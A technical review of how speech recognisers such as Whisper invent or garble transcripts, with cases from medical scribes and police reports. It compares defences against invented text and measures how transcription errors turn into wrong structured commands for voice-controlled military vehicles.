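In its online disclosures, OpenAI advised users not to rely on Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where an inaccurate transcript could have serious consequences. Giving orders to a military vehicle is clearly such a context. But the advice isn't binding. Hugging Face lists the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone build it into a product, and a buyer may not know which recogniser a product contains.

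### Phrases that silence produces

Users have noticed that Whisper tends to write the same few phrases when a recording is silent, and that the phrases depend on the language. Healy, in *The Sound of Silence*, collects several from a public discussion among users:

| Language | Text reported | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | ترجمة نانسي قنقر | Translation by Nancy Qunqar |
| German | Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017 | Subtitling by ZDF (a German broadcaster) for funk, 2017 |
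| German, from another user | Vielen Dank | Thank you very much |
| Romanian | nu uitati sa da-ti like si subscribe | Don't forget to like and subscribe |

The user who reported the Arabic phrase said that complete silence always produced it, but this is one person's experience with one set-up, and the two German answers suggest that results vary. The phrases fit the explanation that Whisper learned from video subtitles. A list of English stock phrases would catch none of them, which matters to any coalition whose soldiers give orders in several languages.

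Whisper can invent text even when it is told which language to expect. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues set it to English and gave it English speech, but one transcript came back in Chinese, with a repeated phrase and "thanks for watching" at the end.

*Hallucination on audio with no speech*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, reports that the recogniser returned random text and also its prompt, the text a developer supplies to help it with names and context. If a military system's prompt contained call signs and sample orders, the same fault could put a plausible order into the transcript of a silent channel. The complaint does not establish how often this happens, but a developer could find out by playing silence to the recogniser with the real prompt in place.

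### Medical notes in 2026

Most of the recent medical cases involve an AI scribe, a product that records a consultation and writes the notes. A scribe is usually a cascade, like the systems for controlling vehicles, so an error in the notes may come from the recogniser or from the program that summarises the transcript.

*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a false statement about drug use in a medical letter. The speech recogniser could have invented the words or misheard something innocent, or a language model could have added the claim to a correct transcript. Nobody can tell which happened without the audio and the transcript.

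Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found that AI scribes got the names of drugs and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 of these products are in use and none is regulated as a medical device. The errors in drug names seem more like ordinary mishearing of rare words than invention, and village names and call signs in a spoken order would be at similar risk.

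A third kind of error can occur even when the recogniser transcribes the speech perfectly. In August 2026 Sebastian Fox and three co-authors posted a study in which they ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes one of their test scenarios, in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead. One scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. Operators also correct themselves, as in "Bravo two, go to Line Amber, no, hold where you are", which contains a cancelled order and a real one.

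### The police officer who became a frog

The best-known police case has the same ambiguity, and there is some confusion about where it happened. In December 2025, FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported that AI software in Heber City had written that an officer turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel said the body camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) helped the story spread widely.

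The local newspaper Park Record gives a different version in *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told the story to the city council in late October, before his department's own trial began. He had heard it from a son-in-law in the West Jordan police. In his version, the film was something like "Harry Potter", and the police report also included a magic book that granted wishes.

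The two accounts are so similar that they probably describe one incident, and the October date suggests it happened in West Jordan. It is also unclear which product wrote the report, because Heber City was testing two, Code Four and Axon's Draft One, and FOX 13 News did not say which one was used. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* attributes the error to Draft One, but that claim would need better evidence if the incident took place in a department other than Heber City's.

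If the police are right about the cause, film actors spoke the words, so the recogniser did not invent them and may have transcribed them accurately. The mistake was to treat film dialogue as a description of what happened to the officer. The table separates the cases by whether the words were spoken or invented.

| Case | Did anyone say it? | Probable source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Softened butter in a mixing bowl | No | The recogniser invented it |
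| An officer becomes a frog | Yes, in a film | The report-writing program mistook dialogue for events |
| A thumb splint | Yes, but the clinician took it back | The summarising program ignored the correction |
| Psychedelic mushrooms | Unknown | Unknown |

The distinction affects which safeguards could work. A program that checks whether a recording contains speech would catch many inventions, but it would accept the film, which contains speech. Armoured vehicles are full of other people's speech, such as crew conversations and loudspeaker orders for other units. Push-to-talk helps, but the microphone can still pick up other voices while the operator holds the button.

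Police forces also have trouble counting such errors. Draft One does not store its original draft, as the digital-rights group EFF has pointed out. There is therefore no record of which words the software wrote and which the officer wrote, or of any false sentences the officer corrected.

*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) cites studies in which report-writing software saved no time and could introduce errors even when officers reviewed the text. Draft One has a setting that inserts obvious errors in each draft to make officers read it. According to Park Record, the Summit County sheriff's office considered the setting necessary, found that it reduced the time saved, and dropped the product. Heber City had left the setting off, and Sever was unaware of it.

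Uncaught errors may reach a court. David Ferguson, who heads an association of Utah defence lawyers, told the newspaper that reading an AI draft could alter an officer's memory. The officer might then testify to what the software wrote. A soldier explaining why a drone moved could make the same honest mistake after reading its log.

### What military cases could show

In one military example, the errors came from translation. In *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation by Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), an Israeli intelligence officer described using Microsoft's Azure service to search transcribed and translated phone calls and messages. The Israeli military can cross-check that material with its own targeting systems. An officer also reported seeing targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew.

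The Israeli military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check the translations. But listening to the original call is an extra step that people under pressure may skip. The investigation found heavy use of transcription tools and OpenAI models but did not establish which models. The case shows that faulty text from recorded speech can contribute to lethal decisions, but the investigation did not trace any mistake to invented speech.

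None of these cases involves a military vehicle acting on an order that nobody gave. A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that this does not happen, since the best-known voice-control products are still in trials and armed forces seldom publish their failures. Operators may also fail to recognise an invented order. If a drone climbs unexpectedly, the operator could easily blame the radio, the wind or a slip of the tongue.

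An absence of reports is weak evidence that invented transcripts are rare. If a force gives n orders and none produces an invented transcript, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After 300 orders without one, the rate could still be 1 per cent, close to what Koenecke and colleagues found. If only one case in ten became public, outsiders would need 3,000 orders without a report to establish the same limit, and they do not know how many orders anyone has given.

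The lack of reported cases would mean more if armed forces used these systems routinely and published accident investigations, as civil aviation does. Investigators would also need the original audio. At 16,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, a four-second order takes up 128 kilobytes, and a thousand orders take up 128 megabytes. That is small enough to store the audio with each transcript and command, although a vehicle that might be captured would have to encrypt it.

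## Filters and retraining against invented text

Developers can try to stop invented text before, during or after recognition, or by retraining the recogniser. The table lists the main defences roughly in processing order, with retraining last because it changes the recogniser itself.

| Defence | Input | Decision rule | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice activity detector (VAD) | Short frames of sound | Keep frames whose speech score is above a threshold | Drops quiet speech and keeps other people's voices |
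| Recogniser's own thresholds | The no-speech probability and the token probabilities | Discard text if the no-speech probability is high and the tokens are improbable | Keeps inventions that score like real speech |
| Phrase list | The finished transcript | Delete text that matches a known invention | Misses new inventions and can delete real speech |
| Edits to internal activity | Numbers inside the recogniser as it runs | Weaken patterns that accompany inventions | Makes the recogniser reject some real speech |
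| Retraining | Recordings with correct transcripts, some of them empty | No explicit rule; the recogniser learns when to write nothing | Can teach the recogniser to write nothing too often |

### Voice activity detectors

A voice activity detector (VAD) scores each frame of audio, typically 10 to 30 milliseconds long, for speech. The simplest kind, an energy gate, measures only loudness. Neural detectors such as Silero and TEN estimate the probability that the frame contains speech.

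Loudness is a poor guide to whether someone is speaking in a noisy vehicle. In *Window Size Matters*, Kumar, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested three speech detectors on 7.1 hours of audiobook speech mixed with nine kinds of noise. They measured how often a random speech frame scored higher than a random frame without speech, so guessing would give 0.5. TEN scored 0.92 and the energy gate, which relies on loudness, scored about 0.76. Silero also reached 0.92 with frames close to the length it was designed for, but only 0.63 with shorter ones, probably because the test program padded them with zeros. A developer fitting a detector into a radio could make the same mistake.

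Background voices are the hardest noise for TEN. Its score fell from 0.92 when the speech was 20 dB stronger than the background voices to 0.51, close to chance, when the speech was 5 dB weaker. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, TEN let through more background talk than Silero, but no more steady noise. Even a perfect VAD would detect speech from anyone, not just the operator.

A good detector is very effective on easier audio. Barański and colleagues tested several defences on short speech recordings with other sounds added before or after the speech.

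| Defence | Transcripts with a detected invention | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| WebRTC, an older VAD | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Loop removal and a phrase list | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, loop removal and a phrase list | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The two zeros are weak evidence, because the researchers detected invented text with the same loop test and phrase list that the filter used to remove it. The word error rates are better evidence, and they are lower with Silero.

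Once the detector has found the speech, the program should extract it instead of muting everything else, because silence also triggers invented text. *The Null Token Knows* (2026) found that extracting each stretch of speech and transcribing it separately worked better than the paper's own method of retraining Whisper to write nothing.

Cutting the audio can also split an order and reverse its meaning. OpenAI's *Create transcription*, the reference page for its online service, lists detector settings for the threshold, the amount of audio to keep before the speech, and the length of silence that ends a segment. If that silence is too short, an operator who pauses for breath after "do not" could produce two segments, and the second would read "cross Line Amber". A push-to-talk system can avoid this by treating everything the operator says before releasing the button as one order.

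For air traffic radio, *V2TATC* (2026) lowered Silero's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, accepted speech as short as 50 milliseconds and kept 800 milliseconds of audio on either side. Those settings seem a sensible starting point for orders. They favour keeping speech, and the padding should add little invented text, since a second of extra sound made almost no difference in Barański and colleagues' earlier test. However, padding cannot restore syllables that the radio did not transmit.

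### The recogniser's own thresholds

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed one part of Whisper's built-in silence check, the limit on the no-speech probability, from its default of 0.6. The table shows averages over three collections of non-speech sounds and two audiobook collections.

| Model | No-speech limit | Non-speech clips that produced text | Real speech rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.9 | 72.36% | 0.00% |
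| Whisper large-v3 | 0.6 | 47.23% | 0.02% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.5 | 45.99% | 0.04% |
| Whisper medium | 0.7 | 42.75% | 0.09% |
| Whisper medium | 0.6 | 29.49% | 0.14% |
| Whisper medium | 0.4 | 13.08% | 0.80% |

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala concluded that adjusting this limit is not enough. That is clearly true of large-v3, which still produced text for almost half the clips at the lowest limit they tried. But lowering the limit to 0.4 helped the medium model, more than halving the number of invented transcripts while losing fewer than one in a hundred recordings of clear speech.

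The average log probability is also a poor measure of confidence in any single word. If eight words in an order each have a probability of 0.99 and the last, "fifty", has 0.5, the average is about −0.09. That is well above Whisper's limit of −1, so the program would keep the order. Checking each word separately would catch this, and some of OpenAI's newer transcription models can return a probability for every token.

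Whisper's compression test for loops can also flag real orders. "Cease fire" repeated five times has a compression ratio of about 2.5, just over the limit of 2.4, so a correct transcript of an urgent order could trigger a second, less predictable attempt at transcription.

These checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. Zolkepli reports that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, offers none of Whisper's thresholds. OpenAI's reference page gives the no-speech limit as "higher than 1.0". A probability cannot exceed 1, so a developer who followed the page literally would never classify a segment as silent.

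### Lists of invented phrases

A phrase filter uses only the text. Barański and colleagues' version first removes loops, then deletes listed phrases from the transcript. To be listed, a phrase had to appear more than four times in their tests on non-speech audio and have a log probability below −10 in a language model trained on Wikipedia. "Thanks for watching" was listed with a score of −13.32, while "Thank you", which is common in real speech, was left off because it scored −9.22.

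Filtering out a short list of invented phrases does not work well on new sounds. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a list of 11 phrases that Whisper often invented on one collection of sounds. Across their three test collections, it lowered the share of clips with text only slightly, from 47.2 to 44.1 per cent. One of the 11 phrases was "I'm going to go to the right", which a language model could mistake for a movement order.

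Zolkepli combined several public lists into one of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. When Whisper large-v3 produced text for clips without speech, 53.6 per cent of those outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list. But roughly a fifth of outputs for clips with speech also matched, so a match alone is not enough reason to delete the text. Barański and colleagues suggest checking the audio again for the sounds of the suspect phrase, which takes more computing.

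For orders, a list of permitted actions is probably more useful than a list of forbidden phrases, because it would reject "thanks for watching" and every other sign-off without anyone having to collect them. Neither list can catch an invented "advance", since that is also a valid order.

### Editing the recogniser's internal activity

Two papers from September 2026 reduce inventions by changing numbers inside Whisper as it runs. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala call their method Hallucination Space Projection. They played Whisper 1,200 environmental sounds and compared its decoder's activity on sounds that produced text with its activity on sounds it correctly rejected. From the differences they calculated a few directions that separate the two groups. For a single direction b of length 1, the edit is

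h′ = h − α(h · b)b

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer of the decoder, and α sets the strength of the edit. At full strength (α = 1), the edit removes the part of h that points along b. For example, if h is (3, 4) and b is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). For large-v3, the edit removes four directions at one layer. It raises the no-speech probability on sounds without speech, so Whisper's usual limit rejects more of these sounds.

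Applying the edit to all audio also makes transcripts of real speech less accurate. The gated version first transcribes the audio normally, then transcribes it again with the edit only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05 (the threshold for large-v3). On average across three sizes of Whisper and three collections of sounds, the share of clips given invented text fell from 31.31 per cent to 2.44 per cent with the edit always on and to 3.74 per cent with the gate.

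The other method is AURA, from Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*. It adjusts the decoder's cross-attention heads, which select the moments of sound to use for the next token. The adjustment grows or shrinks depending on whether a head's attention is stuck on one moment, jumps suddenly, or spreads over the whole recording. The measure of spread is

E = −(1 / ln S) × Σ pₛ ln pₛ

where S is the number of moments and pₛ is the share of attention on moment s. E is 0 if all the attention is on one moment and 1 if it is spread evenly. The researchers trained only 85,800 new numbers, compared with the 1.55 billion in Whisper large-v3, using about 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts.

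| Version of Whisper large-v3 | City sounds that produced text | WER on clean audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| Projection study, untreated | 76.08% | 4.06% |
| Projection, gated | 2.74% | 6.17% |
| Projection, always on | 0.87% | 12.95% |
| AURA study, untreated | 89.18% | 1.91% |
| AURA, 5 passes through the training data | 4.39% | 2.05% |
| AURA, 15 passes | 1.94% | 2.29% |
| AURA, 25 passes | 0.93% | 4.40% |

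The two teams used different software and scoring rules, so each method is best compared with its own untreated model. By that comparison, AURA loses less accuracy for a similar gain. It is unclear whether its design is the reason, because when Shankar and colleagues instead fine-tuned three attention heads that they had already linked to inventions, text appeared on 2.10 per cent of the sounds and the WER was also 2.10 per cent. AURA's practical advantage is that it does not require finding those heads first.

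Aparin and colleagues edited the encoder instead of the decoder, weakening a small set of features that accompanied invented text. On their mixture of non-speech sounds, this reduced the share of clips for which large-v3 produced invented text from 86.88 to 27.33 per cent.

An ordinary VAD compares well with all of these methods. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's comparison on large-v3, gated projection left text on 4.09 per cent of non-speech clips and a VAD on 5.24 per cent. But the projection also rejected 2.86 per cent of the clean audiobook recordings, while the VAD rejected none. At that rate, a unit giving 500 orders a day would lose about 14 of them. I would install the VAD first and consider an internal edit only for the sounds that still got through.

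Neither September paper tested speech over a military radio or under heavy engine noise. A real order spoken under such conditions may also raise the no-speech probability and scatter the model's attention, so both methods could intervene on the recordings where a soldier most needs an accurate transcript.

### Quiet models that miss real speech

Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* is the most useful study of the balance between inventing text and deleting real speech, because it measures both on the same models. The test for invented text used 42 clips of silence with faint room noise, 600 of music and 1,168 of other sounds without speech. The test for deleted speech used 6,267 synthesised clips, in 83 languages, of phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching". A model that had stopped writing such phrases even when they are spoken would fail this second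 test.

Three of the five models were OpenAI's own. The other two were Malaysian versions whose training had included non-speech audio.

| Test | Large-v2 | Large-v3 | Turbo | Malaysian large-v2 | Malaysian turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words written on silence | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% | 35.7% | 16.7% |
| Words written on music | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 69.7% | 31.0% |
| Words written on other sounds | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 76.0% | 9.3% |
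| Spoken phrases recovered | 63.6% | 69.8% | 68.0% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
| WER on clean audiobooks | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Malaysian turbo was by far the least likely to invent text, but it also wrote nothing for 58 per cent of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated. Soldiers repeat the most important orders, so this model could correctly ignore engine noise but also leave out "cease fire, cease fire, cease fire".

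Other models had the opposite problem with repeated speech. Zolkepli divided the number of repetitions each model wrote by the number in the audio. In the worst 5 per cent of clips, this ratio was at least 18 for OpenAI's turbo model and at least 55 and 73 for the two Malaysian ones. For large-v3, the same cutoff was 1. Turbo's smaller size makes it attractive for portable computers, but a relative order such as "climb ten metres" would need protection against these extra repetitions.

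Zolkepli argues that, across the five models, those that invent less text miss more speech. The correlation is only 0.63, which is weak evidence with five models. Malaysian large-v2 also goes against the pattern, since it invented more text than Malaysian turbo and recovered fewer phrases. The Malaysian versions had lost much of their ability in other languages, which would lower phrase recovery even if retraining had not reduced invented text.

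### Why inventions escape testing and spread

Developers can easily miss the problem if they test on recordings that have been cut to fit the speech. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and counted the clips whose transcripts had long loops or had words where Silero found no speech. In AudioSet, which uses YouTube clips that were not cut to fit the speech, 54.70 per cent of clips had one of these faults. The figure was only 0.41 per cent in GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube, along with podcasts, but whose clips contain little except speech. An armed force should therefore test on complete recordings from a radio channel, including the parts where nobody speaks.

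The same tidy recordings may help spread the problem to other models. Developers often run Whisper on untranscribed speech and use the output to train another recogniser. Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper were trained this way, as were Nvidia's Canary-1B-v2 and one version of Parakeet, through a collection called Granary. The developers filter out suspicious transcripts before training. Zolkepli points out that this also removes examples that could have taught the new model to write nothing when there is only noise.

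This is a reasonable argument, but the benchmark includes none of those later models, so it does not show how much they inherited. Canary's developers had also added non-speech audio to its training. Still, shared training data could help explain why the seven recognisers in *HALAS* had thirteen invented words and phrases in common. Buyers who want a second recogniser as a check should ask whether it was trained on Whisper's transcripts.

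### Retraining with empty clips and real phrases

Zolkepli's remedy is to train the recogniser on noise paired with an empty transcript and on speech saying "thank you for watching" paired with those words. The recogniser then has to use the sound to tell them apart, because never outputting the phrase would be wrong half the time.

To test this, Zolkepli fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 in 33 configurations, each with and without 22,845 synthetic clips of spoken phrases. Adding the phrases reduced invented words on real recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved phrase recovery in 32. The table shows the two pairs that reduced invented words the most. In both, unlike in most pairs, the version trained without spoken phrases invented fewer words.

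| Version of large-v3 | Words written on real clips without speech | Spoken phrases recovered | WER on clean audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Rank 64, without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% |
| Rank 64, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |
| Rank 128, without spoken phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% |
| Rank 128, with spoken phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% |

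Rank determines how many numbers the fine-tuning can change. Zolkepli considers the rank-64 version with spoken phrases the best. On silence, it reduced the share of clips with invented words from 61.9 to 2.4 per cent, or from 26 clips to one. But it still wrote words on 47.8 per cent of the real clips without speech, which is far too many for an open radio channel. For orders, the version in the last row may be better, since it halves those inventions and lowers phrase recovery by only about one percentage point.

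Zolkepli had collected the real clips by looking for recordings on which a model failed, so they were a hard test. That explains why the untreated model scored almost 100 per cent, and the retrained one would probably do better on ordinary noise. The gain in phrase recovery may be inflated, since the training and test phrases both came from speech synthesisers. None of the audio had the narrow bandwidth of a radio. The best version also got worse in other languages. Its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5 to 39.8 per cent.

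None of the 66 fine-tuned models deleted more than 0.6 per cent of the clips with repeated speech, whereas Malaysian turbo deleted 58 per cent. This is encouraging for repeated orders because it means a model can be kept from inventing text without deleting so much repeated speech.

Retraining can cause errors that tests on clean speech don't reveal. In *The Null Token Knows*, researchers retrained a small part of Whisper to end the transcript at once when nobody was speaking. Some later versions of large-v3 looked fine on clean recordings but produced empty transcripts for up to 62 per cent of spontaneous speech clips. A developer who tested only on clean recordings could choose one of those versions.

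*Grounded in Sound* (2026) used reinforcement learning, with a separate model judging whether the audio supported each transcript. The researchers then replaced speech with noise that had the same rise and fall in loudness but no words. The recogniser's output shrank by 85 to 90 per cent. On real speech, its output stayed close to its normal length, although this does not show that the words were correct. The results suggest that the recogniser had learned to respond to intelligible speech, which an energy gate cannot do.

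An armed force could apply Zolkepli's idea with its own recordings. It would need hours of channel noise from its vehicles with no one speaking, and real orders spoken in the same noise, including many short or repeated ones. Training on the noise alone might produce a recogniser that ignores short orders such as "abort".

### Why one threshold cannot suit every order

Evaluations of speech detectors already give different errors different weights. *Fearless Steps Challenge Phase-1 Evaluation Plan* (2022), for a contest using recordings from the Apollo missions, asks developers to choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. *Robust Feature Clustering for Unsupervised Speech Activity Detection* (2018), which includes tests on badly degraded radio channels, uses

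cost = 0.25 × false alarm rate + 0.75 × miss rate

This makes a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, whatever the speaker said. For orders, the ratio should depend on the action. Suppose that acting on an invented order costs F, ignoring a real one costs M, and p is the probability that the operator really gave the order. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and ignoring has an expected cost of pM, so the vehicle should act if

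p > F / (F + M)

The costs below are invented, and a commander would set different ones for each mission.

| Order | Cost if invented (F) | Cost if missed (M) | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Switch camera | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cease fire | 10 | 100 | 0.09 |
| Abort | 5 | 100 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for every order, the vehicle would ignore an "abort" that had a 30 per cent chance of being real, although the expected loss is 30 for ignoring it and 3.5 for obeying it. A threshold of 0.05 for every order would fix this, but the vehicle would then obey an "advance" that had only a 10 per cent chance of being real, where the expected loss is 90 for obeying and 1 for ignoring.

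A VAD cannot apply different thresholds to different orders because it acts before the system knows which words the audio contains. Its threshold should therefore be low enough to let a faint "abort" through. The stricter test for "advance" has to come later, when the transcript shows which action the vehicle would take. Retraining and internal edits have the same limitation, since a lenient threshold afterwards cannot recover an "abort" that the recogniser never wrote.

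The probability p is also hard to obtain. Neither Whisper's no-speech probability nor its token probabilities measure it directly, so developers would have to compare these scores with what operators said on many recordings. It also depends on how often noise occurs relative to real orders. If there are 1,000 bursts of noise for every real "abort", and the recogniser turns one burst in 1,000 into "abort", about half of the "abort" transcripts will be false even if it never misses a real one. Given the values in the table, the vehicle should still obey every "abort" transcript.

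If the system is unsure whether it heard "advance", it can ask the operator to confirm. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala likewise suggest keeping doubtful audio for another transcription or a human check instead of discarding it. If the system discards an "abort", the operator may find out only when the vehicle keeps moving.

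## How a wrong transcript becomes a wrong command

A recognition error that gets past the filters reaches the language model as ordinary text. The model may ignore the error, correct it or base the structured command on it.

### What one line of text leaves out

Suppose an operator says, "Bravo two, move up to Line Amber but do not cross it," and a burst of engine noise covers the end of "not". The recogniser scores "now" slightly above "not" and writes "do now cross it". The language model receives this transcript without the audio or any indication that the two words scored almost equally.

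Audio can help a machine interpret an order containing "not", because people often stress that word. It also contains evidence about who is speaking and how far away they are. In a transcript, an order from the operator and a remark from someone else in the vehicle can look identical.

With a score for each word, the system could query only "now". Designers could also give the system several candidate transcripts. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of West Frisian, gave a language model the recogniser's five best transcripts of each recording. In one set-up the model wrote its own corrected version, and in another it returned only the number of the best candidate. Returning a number looks safer for orders, since the model cannot add a word that none of the candidates contains. But the right word may be missing from all five, and if the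 recording contains only noise, all five may be invented.

### Four outcomes

The constructed examples below show what can happen once the language model has the transcript.

| Outcome | Operator says | Transcript | Structured command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless error | Hold at Line Amber | Hold at the Line Amber | action = hold, place = Line Amber |
| Repaired error | Drone two, land | Drone too, land | vehicle = Drone 2, action = land |
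| Different order | Climb to one five zero | Climb to one nine zero | action = climb, height = 190 |
| Invented order | Nothing (engine noise) | Return to base | action = return to base |

Whether the model can repair an error depends largely on whether the wrong word is a valid value. No vehicle is named "Drone too", so the model can infer what the operator meant. But a height of 190 is as valid as 150, so if one is transcribed as the other, the text contains no sign of a mistake.

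Language models can handle many transcription errors. *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (Shapira, Chazan and Cohen, 2025) found that models can tolerate some noise in a transcript, and that the effect depends on the type of error. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini on 2,001 spoken quiz questions in Telugu. One recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of about 30 per cent, but using its transcripts instead of the correct text made only 11.9 per cent of the answers worse and 4.8 per cent better.

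The model can fail without warning. The recogniser turned the Telugu for "What causes ringworm?" into something like "Is Samar caused by hunting?", and Gemini answered "heat" instead of flagging that the question made no sense.

A program that receives an invented transcript such as "Thanks for watching" should issue no command, but some models are poor at recognising when no action is needed. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on spoken requests, some of which called for no action by software. Qwen3-Omni recognised only 43.9 per cent of those cases, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 recognised 73.1 per cent. These models processed synthetic speech directly, without a transcript, so the figures are only indirect evidence about invented text in a cascade. Nobody appears to have published a test that feeds typical invented transcripts to a program that commands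 vehicles.

### SpeechEvalX

Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, measured how often recognition errors change what a language model does. Their test, SpeechEvalX, uses 594 voice-assistant requests from two public collections. For 540 of them, the right response is one tool call, an instruction to software with an action and its values, much like a structured command. The other 54 should produce no call.

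The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, a perfect transcript of each request and the transcripts from three speech recognisers.

| Transcript | WER | Correct actions, out of 594 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 489 | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 445 | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 435 | 73.2% |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 427 | 71.9% |

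The language model got 105 requests wrong even with perfect transcripts. With Whisper's transcripts it got 149 wrong, so recognition errors added a net 44 failures, or 30 per cent of the total. With Paraformer's transcripts it got 167 wrong, a net increase of 62. Recognition errors may have broken somewhat more requests than these net figures show, because an error occasionally turns a wrong action into the right one.

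With a perfect recogniser in place of Whisper, the system would therefore still fail on more than one request in six. Recognition errors would probably cause a much larger share of the failures over a military radio, because even after fine-tuning, the best recogniser on Chicago police recordings had a WER more than four times as high as Whisper's in this test.

To find out which words matter most, the researchers took 210 of the requests and made several versions of each, with one small edit per version. For example, one version of a request to set the temperature to 22 might change "the" to "a", and another might change "22" to "32". Both edits add the same amount to the WER. The table shows the results for Qwen, with the net loss for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the last column.

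| Type of word edited | Actions newly wrong | Actions newly right | Net loss, Qwen | Net loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 points | 23.3 points |
| Number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 points | 19.0 points |
| Name | 40 | 4 | 17.1 points | 15.7 points |
| Word that indicates the action | 30 | 4 | 12.4 points | 10.5 points |
| Other value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 points | 8.6 points |
| Function word, such as "the" (control) | 8 | 2 | 2.9 points | 3.3 points |
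| Other unimportant word (control) | 5 | 2 | 1.4 points | 1.0 point |

An error in a negation did about nine times as much damage as an error in a function word. Military orders consist mostly of the words in the upper rows. In "Bravo two, hold at Line Amber until fourteen fifty", the software could clearly do without only "at", so a given WER should do more damage to an order like this than to a chatty request to a household assistant.

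Most of the edited negations did no new harm, perhaps because the rest of the request often made the meaning clear, although the paper does not examine this. A short order such as "Do not cross Line Amber" contains nothing else to show that crossing is forbidden.

The number of wrong words is a weak guide to whether an action will fail. A statistical model using the size and kind of edit and the length and source of the request could rank a harmful edit above a harmless one 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding measures of meaning and a flag for important words raised this to 73 per cent, and adding the exact type of word raised it to 78. An armed force comparing recognisers should therefore count errors in numbers, names and negations separately.

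Errors by the real recognisers followed a similar pattern. The action failed for 20 of the 42 transcripts with a wrong negation and 35 of the 104 with a wrong number, but for only 19 of the 201 with a wrong function word. Many of these transcripts contained several errors, so the failures cannot be attributed to one type of word alone.

### Why format checks miss most of these errors

The edits in SpeechEvalX produced 216 newly wrong actions. In 103 of them the model called the right tool with a wrong value, and in 42 it called the wrong tool. Another 48 had missing or invalid fields, 17 involved a wrong decision about whether to act, and 6 were malformed. Software that checks the format of a command would catch the malformed ones and many of those with missing fields, but it would pass most of the 145 with a wrong tool or value, which are two-thirds of the total.

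*Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more elaborate check. A set of rules lists the details that each robot action may have. If the language model's output breaks a rule, the system sends it back with an error report, and the model tries again. This should work well for incomplete commands, but a wrong value of the right kind still satisfies every rule. Retrying also carries some risk, because the model may turn an obviously broken command into one that is valid but wrong.

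*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also found that language models choose actions more reliably than values. It tested seven models on simulated phone calls to businesses. Six of them earned 82.3 to 88.7 per cent of the available points for choosing the right operation, but only 64.9 to 78.1 per cent for the values. Most of these errors were unrelated to speech recognition. Only 32 to 40 calls per model contained garbled or split text, which the researchers consider too few to support general claims.

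One paper opens with the example of a caller who wants to move a delivery and a recogniser that gets one digit of the tracking number wrong. The courier's database can reject a number that matches no parcel. Checking a grid reference against a map would rarely catch the same error, since nearly every combination of digits refers to a real place.

### How far the SpeechEvalX figures carry over

SpeechEvalX uses synthetic English speech and civilian requests. Both language models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, although 7 or 8 billion parameters is about what a portable computer can run.

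Larger and newer models seem to lose less performance when they work from transcripts instead of clean text. Laskar and colleagues compared clean text with transcripts from an OpenAI recogniser for 313 customer-service requests, also using synthetic speech.

| Language model | Score with clean text | Score with transcripts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 71.3 | 1.7 points |
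| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 58.9 | 3.3 points |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 | 5.2 points |

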